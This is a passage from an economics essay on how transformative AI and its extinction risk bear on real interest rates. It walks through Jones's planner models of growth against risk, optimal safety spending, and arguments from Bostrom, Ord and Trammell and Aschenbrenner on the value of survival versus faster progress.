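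Christensen and Rudebusch found a similar result using a much shorter window, from the day before each release to the day after. Their estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around 26 releases up to September 2025. That is only about a hundredth of a point per release, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Under the Ramsey formula, the natural rate should rise, not fall, if AI news makes investors expect faster growth for everyone.

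### How transformative AI could lower interest rates

Faster growth could lower yields if the people who gain from it are not the people who buy safe bonds. The economist Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model of this kind, and its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In the model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors earn on shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%.

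The Ramsey formula applies to each saver's own consumption, so applying it to average consumption can mislead. Suppose workers consume 60 units a year and shareholders consume 40. Over ten years, workers' consumption falls to 57 and shareholders' rises to 193, so total consumption grows from 100 to 250. If everyone's consumption grew at the same rate as the total, the interest rate at ρ = 1% and θ = 2 would be about 19%. But suppose only workers hold safe bonds. Their consumption falls by about 0.5% a year, so the interest rate at which they are content to hold bonds is 1% − 2 × 0.5%, or about zero.

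Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism in Maresca's model similarly. AI shifts wealth towards people who invest in risky assets. The people who set the price of safe bonds may own few risky assets, and their wages may become less valuable, so they expect to consume less even as the economy consumes more. They save to prepare for this.

In 2023, Chow and colleagues had already considered inequality and thought it would dampen the rise in rates but not prevent it. They argued that prices depend mostly on the wealthy, who would want to spend some of their future riches early, and that growth of 30% would be impossible without benefiting the whole economy.

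The first of these replies works only if the wealthy can borrow. In the example, the owners' consumption grows by nearly 16% a year, so they would borrow at any rate below about 32%. If they borrowed from workers on a large scale, the interest rate would rise until owners wanted to borrow only as much as workers were willing to lend. The rate can stay at zero only if something limits this borrowing. Lenders may refuse to lend that much against profits that do not exist yet, or the profits may be so uncertain that owners are afraid to promise fixed repayments. An equity premium above 20% implies that shares are very risky for the people who hold them.

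Maresca's result also shows that it matters which interest rate a model refers to. In an AK economy without risk, r is both the return on machines and the yield on bonds. In Maresca's model, investors in shares earn more than 20% a year while safe bonds earn almost nothing, so low government bond yields can coexist with the high returns on capital that make rapid growth possible. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) considers the same kind of inequality but reaches the opposite result. It assumes that people compete for wealth before AI arrives, which raises one-year rates to 10–16%.

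Two other explanations for falling yields are also compatible with faster growth. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others, so if AI makes them richer, total saving rises and interest rates fall. Or investors may think AI will increase tax revenue and make American government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the second explanation, because the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear change around the releases.

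They also cite work by Daniel Björkegren, who found that yields fall around the release of proprietary models but rise around the release of models that anyone can download and run. This would fit an explanation based on who benefits, if investors expect freely available models to spread the gains more widely. The evidence is only suggestive, since the two kinds of release may differ in other ways, but evidence of this sort could help decide between Maresca's model and the simple Ramsey formula.

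None of these explanations changes the prediction for extinction. If AI kills workers and owners alike, neither group has a reason to hold bonds. The objection based on inequality therefore applies to the formula's θg term, which depends on whose consumption g describes, but not to h.

### Other forces that move real rates

If AI news lowers yields, something else must explain why they have risen. Christensen and Rudebusch estimate that the natural rate in the United States has increased by roughly one percentage point since 2020. News about government borrowing explains about a fifth of the increase, and the rate fell slightly around Federal Reserve meetings. They call the rest a puzzle. Investors may also have learned about AI gradually, through company reports and everyday experience, and a study of release dates would not detect this.

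AI can raise interest rates even if nobody expects it to transform the economy. Companies that build data centres compete with other borrowers for money, materials and workers. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) finds that this investment is pushing rates up, but that a decline in housing investment offsets it for now. People whose shares have gained value are also spending more, and AI is raising some prices. AI might later reduce inflation by lowering costs, but Horwich sees no evidence of this yet.

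Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will eventually affect interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Fed governor Michael Barr, who expects AI to raise the natural rate because businesses will invest more and households will save less. He has modestly raised his own estimate of that rate. Fed chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to hold down costs and inflation enough for the central bank to keep rates lower.

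These forces are large enough to hide the signal Chow and colleagues were looking for. A 20% chance of doom or bliss within thirty years would add 0.7 percentage points to the thirty-year yield, which is less than the unexplained part of the increase since 2020. A building boom that later fails could raise the yield by a further 0.7 points, and a weaker economy could lower it even if investors' view of AI stayed the same. A ten-year real yield of 10% would be much harder to explain without AI.

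## Jones's model of growth against extinction risk

The prospects of fast growth and extinction both raise interest rates, so a society cannot use bond yields to decide whether to accept a risk of extinction for the sake of growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones treats that choice as a planner's problem. In his model, AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries some chance of killing everyone, and the planner decides how long to use it.

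### When to stop

Suppose consumption per person grows at rate g while the AI runs, and the extinction hazard is h a year. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−hT). To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk happen at once, after which survivors consume the same amount for ever. If death has a utility of zero, the planner chooses T to maximise

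e^(−hT) u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population and pure time preference only multiply this total, so they do not affect the choice.

One more year of use brings a probability h of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to utility. The planner should stop when the two are equal:

**v(c) = g/h, where v(c) = u(c) / (c u′(c)).**

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it from the value of a statistical life that American regulators use, which is the amount people pay to avoid one expected death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, that amount is $10 million. Spread over the forty years that a typical 40-year-old has left, it comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

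The standard utility function needs one addition. At θ = 2 it is always negative, so every life would be worse than death. Jones adds a constant ū:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), for θ other than 1
u(c) = ū + ln c, for θ = 1.

If today's consumption is 1 and v is 6, ū is 6 at θ = 1, 7 at θ = 2 and 6.5 at θ = 3. For θ above 1, ū is also the bliss level of utility.

If g is 10% and h is 1%, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption:

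| θ | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to additional consumption. With logarithmic utility this happens slowly, since v is 6 + ln c and reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold. At θ = 2, v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

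If h is 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever θ is, because g/h is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. The dividing line is a hazard of 1.7% a year. Jones says he made up both hazard rates, and nobody can measure the real one precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

A safer AI can lead the planner to accept more total risk, because the planner runs it for longer. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, the planner with θ = 1 runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a 50% chance of extinction. With θ = 2, the planner runs it for 11 years and accepts a 5% chance.

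### A single gamble

Curvature matters just as much if society takes the whole risk at once. Suppose an AI kills everyone immediately with probability q and otherwise raises consumption permanently, while consumption without it stays as it is. The highest acceptable risk is

q = 1 − u(today)/u(with AI).

Today's utility is 6 for every value of θ under Jones's calibration. A tenfold rise in consumption brings it to 8.3 at θ = 1 but only to 6.9 at θ = 2.

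| Consumption rises | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Without limit | Any risk short of certainty | 14% | 8% |

At θ = 2, the average American already has six sevenths of the utility that any amount of consumption could provide. An AI can add at most the remaining seventh, so no amount of wealth justifies an extinction risk above about 14%. In general, the maximum acceptable risk is 1/(1 + (θ − 1)v).

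At θ = 1, a person consuming $40,000 a year would accept a 50% chance of immediate death in return for about $16 million a year if they survived. At θ = 2, the same person would refuse the gamble for any sum. Most people would probably refuse it too, which is a reason to distrust logarithmic utility (θ = 1) for gambles of this size. Jones finds it unappealing that a planner with θ = 1 would risk almost certain extinction for infinite consumption.

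Jones's second model makes the comparison fairer by including the growth in consumption that people would have without AI, which is 2% a year. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite at once in a singularity. The extinction risk comes once, at the start. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive, so births partly offset ρ and deaths add to it. Jones sets ρ minus the birth rate at 1% and yearly mortality at 1%, for a total discount rate of 2%.

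| Highest acceptable risk | θ = 1.01 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Singularity | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Singularity, mortality halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Allowing for ordinary growth without AI halves the ceiling at θ = 2, from 14% to 7%, because people would get much closer to bliss anyway. Infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth, which makes people more than ten times richer within 25 years.

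### When AI also lengthens lives

The bottom half of the table assumes that AI also cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. At θ = 3, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

More goods add little utility for people who are already near its upper limit, but another year of life adds a whole year's utility. If utility is the same every year and the planner discounts at 2%, the future is worth 50 years of utility. Halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% lowers the discount rate to 1.5% and raises that value to 67 years. The planner would accept any extinction risk below 25% for this gain, whatever the value of θ. The planner doesn't need to care about additional people either. A selfish person with ρ = 1% would make the same trade, accepting a risk of dying from AI in return for a lower risk of dying from cancer or heart disease.

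Lower discounting greatly strengthens the effect. When Jones reduces ρ minus the birth rate to −0.45%, the ceiling on acceptable risk for a singularity with θ = 2 falls to 3.1% without the medical benefit and rises to 91% with it. The 91% depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed birth rate, under which lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster for ever. If the number of births each year is fixed instead and there is no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

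All these large numbers depend on the assumption that only the dangerous AI can produce the medical advances. In slides from August 2025, Jones raises the possibility of concentrating on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research. If such systems halved mortality safely, people would live longer whether or not they took the gamble. The acceptable risk for 10% growth at θ = 2 would then fall from 29% to about 4%.

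The ceilings also apply only to a choice between using the AI now and never using it. For a planner with θ = 2 and no medical benefit, a 4% risk is below the 4.9% ceiling, so using the AI now is better than never using it. But waiting ten years would be better than either if it lowered the risk to less than 2.9%. If the AI would also halve mortality, a delay has to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile. Ten years of waiting would have to cut a 10% risk to about 5%. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, includes the option of a pause, and in the corrected code from August 2025, pausing is sometimes best.

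### How much to spend on safety

Money may reduce the risk as well as time. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI in any case. They divide their income y between consumption and safety spending x for some years, and then face a single extinction risk q(x). They maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − q(x)) βV,

where V is the utility of the rest of their lives and β discounts it. At the best level of spending, the utility they lose by giving up another dollar equals the utility it is expected to save:

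u′(c) = −q′(x) βV.

In the baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending, and half of it is avoidable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The danger comes after ten years, θ is 2, and a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at the $56,000 a year that Jones uses here. He finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

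| Assumption (baseline) | Lower value | Best spending, % of GDP | Higher value | Best spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3 | 2% | 23.2 |
| Share of risk that is avoidable (50%) | 20% | 5.9 | 80% | 20.8 |
| Part of avoidable risk that a year's GDP removes (50%) | 20% | 7.2 | 80% | 12.5 |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3 | $15 million | 20.2 |
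| Years until the danger (10) | 5 | 16.9 | 20 | 10.2 |

Optimal spending depends most on the size of the risk and the share of it that can be avoided. Making spending more effective does not always raise the optimal amount, because a very effective programme needs less money to reduce the risk. The baseline counts only people now alive, and including a future population as large as today's raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP. Across ten million random combinations of assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in a third of them, where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

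These percentages are inconsistent with the value of life Jones bases them on. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to $134,000 per person. That spending reduces risk by a third of a percentage point, which works out to about $40 million per life saved, four times the model's value of a life. The March 2025 draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods, so it overstates the value of safety by a factor of ten.

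With consistent units, optimal spending in the baseline is zero. It rises to 8.3% of GDP if the risk without spending is 5% instead of 1%, and to 15.8% if the risk is 10%. These higher risks are in line with a survey Jones cites, in which the median estimate among more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a risk of 1%, spending is worthwhile only if spending a year's GDP would remove more than about 80% of the avoidable part of the risk.

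The model may also be too pessimistic about the first dollars. It has no cheap precautions, and any reduction in risk costs a noticeable part of GDP. Jones gives a rougher formula that avoids this assumption. If 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, the best total is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

of one year's GDP, which is 0.18% a year over a decade. For the United States that would be roughly $56 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

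So there is a good case for spending far more than that, but not for Jones's particular figures. Jones puts the minimum at 1% of American GDP, or over $310 billion a year, in an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* also concludes that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if governments ignore future generations.

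### Evidence on curvature and the value of life

For gambles, the relevant meaning of θ is risk aversion. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate risk aversion from people's willingness to shift consumption over time. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, they found an average of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. In Jones's first model, the optimal length of time to use AI is forty years for some values in that range and less than five for others.

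More estimates of this kind may not settle the matter, because they come from ordinary changes in consumption. The value of a singularity depends on whether utility has a ceiling at levels of wealth that nobody has experienced. Suppose utility is logarithmic until people are ten times richer than today, and θ is 2 from there on. Every study of present behaviour would find θ = 1, which implies that the highest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption in the single gamble is almost 100%, but the correct figure would be 36%.

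The value of life is just as important. The US Department of Transportation now values a life at $14.2 million, but consumption has also risen since Jones chose his numbers. With his later consumption figure of $56,000, a year of life is still worth about six years of consumption. If it were worth only three, the ceiling at θ = 2 would be 25% instead of 14%. If it were worth twelve, the ceiling would be 8%.

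Growiec and Prettner show how much this assumption can change the result. Their planner has θ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, and compares growth of 1.75% without AI to 30% with it. The planner would accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. They set utility to zero at the level of consumption that only just keeps people alive, rather than using data on the value of life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. With Jones's value of 6, the same planner would accept a risk of about 16%, so the very low tolerance in their paper comes mainly from where they set utility to zero.

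They also calculate how much consumption people would give up to remove the risk if AI development cannot be stopped. With θ = 1 and growth of 30%, it is worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even after this sacrifice, 30% growth would return people to their original consumption in seven years.

### From small risks to extinction

The $10 million figure comes from small risks to individuals. A worker who takes a slightly dangerous job for higher pay expects family, friends and everyone else to live on if an accident kills the worker. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people see these two outcomes as very different and that their view would justify more caution.

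Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for the difference. A family or a species can survive the deaths of some members by having more children, but it cannot recover if everyone dies at once. People may therefore tolerate a higher risk of their own death than of human extinction. If extinction is twice as bad as the loss of all the individual lives alone, the 14% ceiling at θ = 2 falls to 8%.

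### Whose consumption, whose risk

Jones calibrates the model to an average American, but extinction would kill everyone, including poorer people, who have more to gain from growth. At θ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept an extinction risk of up to 29% in exchange for unlimited consumption, twice the average American's limit.

The formula fails for the very poor. At θ = 2, utility falls to zero at about $5,700 a year, a seventh of average American consumption, which implies that anyone consuming less would be better off dead. A large part of the world's population lives on less. A formula with a constant θ, calibrated to the value of life in rich countries, therefore cannot describe what most people have to lose.

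The planner also gives everyone the same increase in consumption. Suppose AI makes half the population ten times richer and leaves the other half no richer. At θ = 2, the acceptable risk is then 7%, compared with 12% if everyone shared the same total gain equally.

In practice, a few companies and governments make the decision. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the people in charge are unusually willing to take risks, so a θ of 1 or less may describe them better than it describes the public. Competition adds to the problem even if they are cautious. Gilson reports that Jones compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a laboratory that slows down loses its position while the others continue and most of the danger remains. Each may race ahead at a level of risk that all of them would reject if they decided together. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research and adopting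 international controls like those on nuclear weapons.

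## The value of the long-run future: reaching it sooner or more safely

Jones's planner weighs extinction against richer and longer lives at an ordinary discount rate. Extinction is a much greater loss to a planner who follows Ramsey and gives every year equal weight, because the distant future then counts in full. A planner can bring progress forward or make humanity more likely to survive. These can be worth about the same at a discount rate of 2%, but without discounting, a better chance of survival is worth far more, unless faster progress itself makes people safer.

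### What a year of progress is worth

Suppose all kinds of progress, from technology to institutions, move forward by one year, while humanity still ends on the same date. People skip a year at today's utility and get an additional year at the highest level they reach. The gain is at most

**bliss − present utility,**

which is the gap in Ramsey's 1928 saving rule. Keynes's argument for the rule used the same swap in reverse, with a short delay instead of an advance. For the family in Ramsey's example, moving the whole plan forward by a year is worth 5 units of utility. The length of the future makes no difference to the gain.

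It makes all the difference to the value of survival. With constant utility U and a constant extinction hazard h, the future is worth

**∫ U e^(−(ρ+h)t) dt = U/(ρ + h).**

Suppose bliss is 1, present utility is 0.5 and h is 0.1% a year. Without discounting, a future at bliss is worth 1/0.001, or 1,000 years of bliss. Raising the chance of surviving an immediate danger by one percentage point is then worth 10 years of bliss, while a one-year advance is worth at most 0.5. With ρ = 2%, the future is worth only 48 years of bliss and the percentage point is worth 0.48, so the two are almost equal. The undiscounted planner would therefore accept at most 0.05 percentage points of extinction risk to gain the year, and the planner with ρ = 2% would accept about one point.

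The table shows the value of one percentage point more survival, in years of bliss, for other hazard rates.

| Yearly hazard after the danger has passed | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5% | ρ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.7 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

These figures assume that the population is constant, extinction has a utility of zero, survivors reach bliss at once and the advance does not change the hazard. If utility instead rises steadily to bliss over fifty years, the percentage point is worth 0.39 and the advance 0.31 at ρ = 2% and h = 0.1%. The figures also depend on present utility. In Jones's calibration with θ = 2, the average American's utility is already six sevenths of bliss, so a year's advance is worth at most 0.14.

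Logarithmic utility has no bliss level, and the value of an advance has no fixed limit. With Jones's present utility of 6, growth of 2% a year for ever and no discounting, a one-year advance adds 0.02 units in every later year, or 20 units over an expected 1,000 years. But the whole future is worth 26,000 units, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 260 units, still 13 times as much.

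### Bostrom's and Ord's comparisons

*Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), begins with a seemingly overwhelming case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, we would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second we delayed settling them. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

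Bostrom then argued that these numbers support putting safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could delay settlement by decades at most. For a utilitarian who counts all potential lives equally, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of never settling them is worth a delay of more than ten million years. This comparison depends on the length of the delay relative to the length of the future, but not on the number of stars, because more stars would raise the value of speed and survival by the same proportion.

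Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, works this out for a future of any shape. Let v₀ be the value of a year now, v_τ the value of a year at the end, v̄ the average and τ the number of years in between. An advance of d years is worth about

(v_τ − v₀) d,

while raising the probability of survival by a proportion p is worth

p v̄ τ.

If humanity spends most of its time on a high plateau, v̄ is close to v_τ, and today's value is small by comparison. The advance is then better only if d/τ is greater than p. For a species that lasts a million years, reaching every stage one year sooner is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks improving survival by that much would be much easier.

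The comparison changes if value grows exponentially until the end. If it grows at 2% a year, a one-year advance makes every later year 2% better, which is as good as a 2% proportional increase in the chance of survival. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long. If people spread through space at a steady speed, value might grow with the cube of time, and a one-year advance in a million-year future would add only four parts in a million to its total value.

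A permanent increase in the speed of progress would be worth more than a single advance, because people would get further ahead every year. However, most discoveries would have happened eventually, so making one sooner usually only brings progress forward. Ord points out, for example, that people invented agriculture independently in at least five places. Extinction is different because nobody can reverse it.

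### When progress brings the end forward

The calculation so far assumes that humanity ends on a fixed date. That would be reasonable if the cause were an asteroid or the death of the sun. But if people eventually invent something that kills everyone, faster progress also brings that invention forward. Humanity then loses a year at its present utility and gains nothing in return, so in the example the advance is worth −0.5. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

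The problem does not appear in growth models with an endless future, because there is always another good year to bring forward. Ord finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme. Discounting does not remove the problem either. A planner with a high ρ might still prefer faster progress, but only because the planner gives so little weight to the people who lose the final year.

Ord allows for an important exception, which is that moving forward a year might also let people skip that year's danger. Without discounting, the gain from the skip is

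hV − u₀,

where h is the hazard in the skipped year, V the value of the future after it and u₀ present utility. With the 0.1% hazard, skipping a year avoids an expected loss of one year of bliss and gives up half a year, for a net gain of 0.5. If this year's hazard is 1% and every later year's is 0.1%, the gain is 9.5 years of bliss. This exceeds the earlier limit because the advance also makes people safer.

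The value of speed therefore depends mainly on whether danger comes from spending time at a given level of technology, and on whether later levels are safer. Natural disasters give little reason to hurry, since by one estimate the risk that natural causes will drive humans extinct is below one in 870,000 a year. Any period of great danger that progress could shorten must then be caused by humans.

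### Reasons to value survival less

The value of survival also depends on later levels being safer, as David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward*, which Harris (2023) condenses for a general audience in *Summary*. If the hazard never falls, eliminating it for one century is worth only about as much as that century. A future with a constant hazard h is worth U/h, and a safe century followed by the same hazard is worth 100U + U/h, so the gain is 100U whatever h is. At a hazard of 1% a year, the safe century removes a 63% chance of extinction, yet it adds no more value than it would at 0.1%.

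People who think the world is very dangerous may therefore have less reason than they suppose to prevent a particular catastrophe, because another will probably follow. This conclusion need not hold if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils", and Thorstad complains that writers have mostly asserted its existence without defending the claim.

Suppose a planner sees a 90% chance that the hazard will stay at 1% and a 10% chance that it will soon fall to 0.01%. Without discounting, one percentage point more survival is worth 10.9 years of bliss on average, and over nine tenths of that comes from the 10% chance of a safer future. Thorstad's argument therefore greatly lowers the value of survival only for someone nearly certain that the danger will last. However, the value that remains depends on a guess about the distant future.

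Ord accepts that assumptions about such long periods are unreliable, and that without discounting they can determine the whole answer. He therefore leaves the length of the future open and compares how the value of different actions grows as that length increases. Preventing extinction suits this approach because we can fairly easily predict that an extinct species will not recover. Whether survivors will have good lives is harder to predict. If there is a one-in-four chance that the long future will be as bad as bliss is good, the 10 years in the example fall to 5.

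The value of survival also shrinks on the view Bostrom calls person-affecting, which counts the harm extinction does to people who live anyway but not the new lives it prevents. Bostrom assumes that sudden extinction would take about forty years of life from each living person. Even with ρ = 0, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is then worth at most 0.4 years of bliss per person, close to the 0.5 from a year's advance.

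Bostrom adds that some people now alive might live for an extremely long time if medicine advances fast enough. Someone with a person-affecting view should then care a great deal about speed, and weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. Jones's cases with lower mortality involve the same tradeoff.

### A planner who can buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suggest that existential risk will eventually fall because people are willing to pay more for safety as they get richer. Existential risk here means extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In their model, better technology raises this risk, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up to lower it.

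Let A be the most that people could consume with current technology, and let x be the fraction of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous technologies. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard is

**h = h₀ A^a x^b, with b > a > 0 and b > 1.**

If x stays the same, a 1% improvement in technology raises the hazard by a%. Reducing x by 1% lowers the hazard by b%. With a = 1 and b = 2, doubling technology would double the hazard if x stayed the same. But if people keep their consumption at its old level, x halves, which divides the hazard by four, so the net effect is to halve it.

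This is why b must exceed a. Otherwise, even spending all the proceeds of growth on safety would not reduce the danger, and people could escape catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. Aschenbrenner warned in an earlier paper without Trammell, *Existential Risk and Growth*, that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy. The condition b > 1 means that additional safety spending achieves less and less. Nobody has measured a or b, and the formula is a guess. Growiec and Prettner prefer milder formulas for their own work, in which the hazard has an upper limit or rises only with the logarithm of consumption.

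The planner discounts at an ordinary ρ and need not care especially about the distant future. Let v be the discounted value of the future, given that humanity is still alive. Consuming 1% more adds 1% of C u′(C) to utility now, but it also raises the hazard by b%, with an expected loss of b% of hv. Once the planner is spending anything on safety, the two are equal:

**C u′(C) = b h v.**

While people are poor, the left-hand side is larger even if they consume everything, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, the future becomes more valuable and, with θ above 1, another 1% of consumption matters less. From some date on, the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the pattern in which pollution first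 rises and then falls as a country develops.

The rate at which the hazard falls depends on θ. Under constant curvature, C u′(C) equals C^(1−θ), so the planner's condition gives

h = C^(1−θ)/(bv).

When θ is above 1, the value of the future approaches an upper limit as consumption keeps growing. The hazard then falls fast enough that total risk stays finite, so humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

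With θ = 1, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that catastrophe is certain in the end. If ρ and g are both 2%, a = 1 and b = 2, the hazard eventually falls to about 1/t, where t is the number of years since the start. The chance of survival then halves each time t doubles. With θ = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the hazard settles at 0.5% a year. A θ above 1 makes people here use their wealth to reduce the risks they already face, whereas in Jones's model it makes them refuse to take large risks to become richer.

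Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with ρ = 2%, θ = 1.5, g = 2%, a = 1 and b = 2. They start in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and set h₀ so that the hazard is about 0.1% today. The hazard peaks roughly 25 years from now, and the probability of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. In the long run consumption still grows at 0.8% a year, while the hazard falls by 0.4% a year.

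There is some evidence that people buy more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites health's growing share of spending and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But health care protects people from ordinary deaths, and they may not pay as readily to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They consider this much too low as a measure of 1 − x, because it leaves out regulation and any spending that also serves other purposes.

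### Why faster growth can lower total risk

Faster growth raises the hazard sooner, so it can look reckless while it is happening. But total risk is the hazard added up over time. If each level of technology has its own hazard, the total is

∫ h(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Doubling the speed of progress through some range of technology halves the time people spend in that range, and so halves the risk they accumulate there. They also reach the later, safer levels sooner. Faster growth also makes the future more valuable, which justifies more spending on safety even before people become richer, once the planner has begun spending on it.

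In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Halving the hazard for the next 18 years through better safety measures would achieve the same. A planner who does not discount the future would welcome either, but the comparison shows that general growth can be a weak safety policy.

Stopping technological growth for ever is much worse. If technology and the hazard stay at today's levels, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Growth that slows too much also makes catastrophe certain. With the simulation's values, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time.

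Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare growth with patience, since both lead the planner to give up more consumption for safety. Patience has a much larger effect once the value of the future is close to its upper limit. With their parameters, halving ρ then lowers the hazard by 43%, while doubling technology lowers it by 13%. Better technology also brings new dangers, so some of the extra safety spending only offsets them. Technology would have to improve sixteenfold, which takes 139 years at 2% growth, to reduce the hazard as much as halving ρ does.

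### Danger from inventing new technology

The argument for speed assumes that the danger is what economists call state risk, which comes from living with a technology. Nuclear weapons are an example, since every year they exist brings some chance of war. Transition risk, by contrast, comes from developing or first using something new. An experiment that might go disastrously wrong is just as dangerous whether people run it this year or next.

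Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk by multiplying the hazard by a power of the speed of progress, (dA/dt)^ζ. If safety policy stays the same, moving through a range of technology twice as fast multiplies the total risk over that range by 2^(ζ−1). At ζ = 1, as in Jones's first model of AI, speed does not change the total risk. At ζ = 1.5, where experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, doubling the speed adds 41% to the risk. If all risk is transition risk, stopping is the safest choice because people never run the later experiments.

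The results become more favourable to speed if the planner responds with more safety spending. Once that spending is under way, a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever

ζ < 1 + b/(θ − 1),

which is 5 for b = 2 and θ = 1.5. But the formula assumes that one safety measure protects against all simultaneous experiments. That makes sense for testing wastewater to detect a new disease, which works however many laboratories are active. It does not make sense for protective equipment that each laboratory needs. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their model exaggerates this advantage, and they conclude only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

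Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and could easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper in the business newsletter 2PM, takes this to mean that people should respond to danger by speeding up.

The safest growth rate may be positive but still lower than the present one. Suppose ζ = 2 and safety policy is fixed. If state risk is 0.1% a year and transition risk is 0.4% a year at the present speed, total risk is lowest at half that speed. The same progress then takes twice as long, which doubles the accumulated state risk but halves the accumulated transition risk, so the total falls by a fifth. If state risk were instead 0.4% a year and transition risk 0.1%, the safest speed would be twice the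 present one.

### When safety policy falls short

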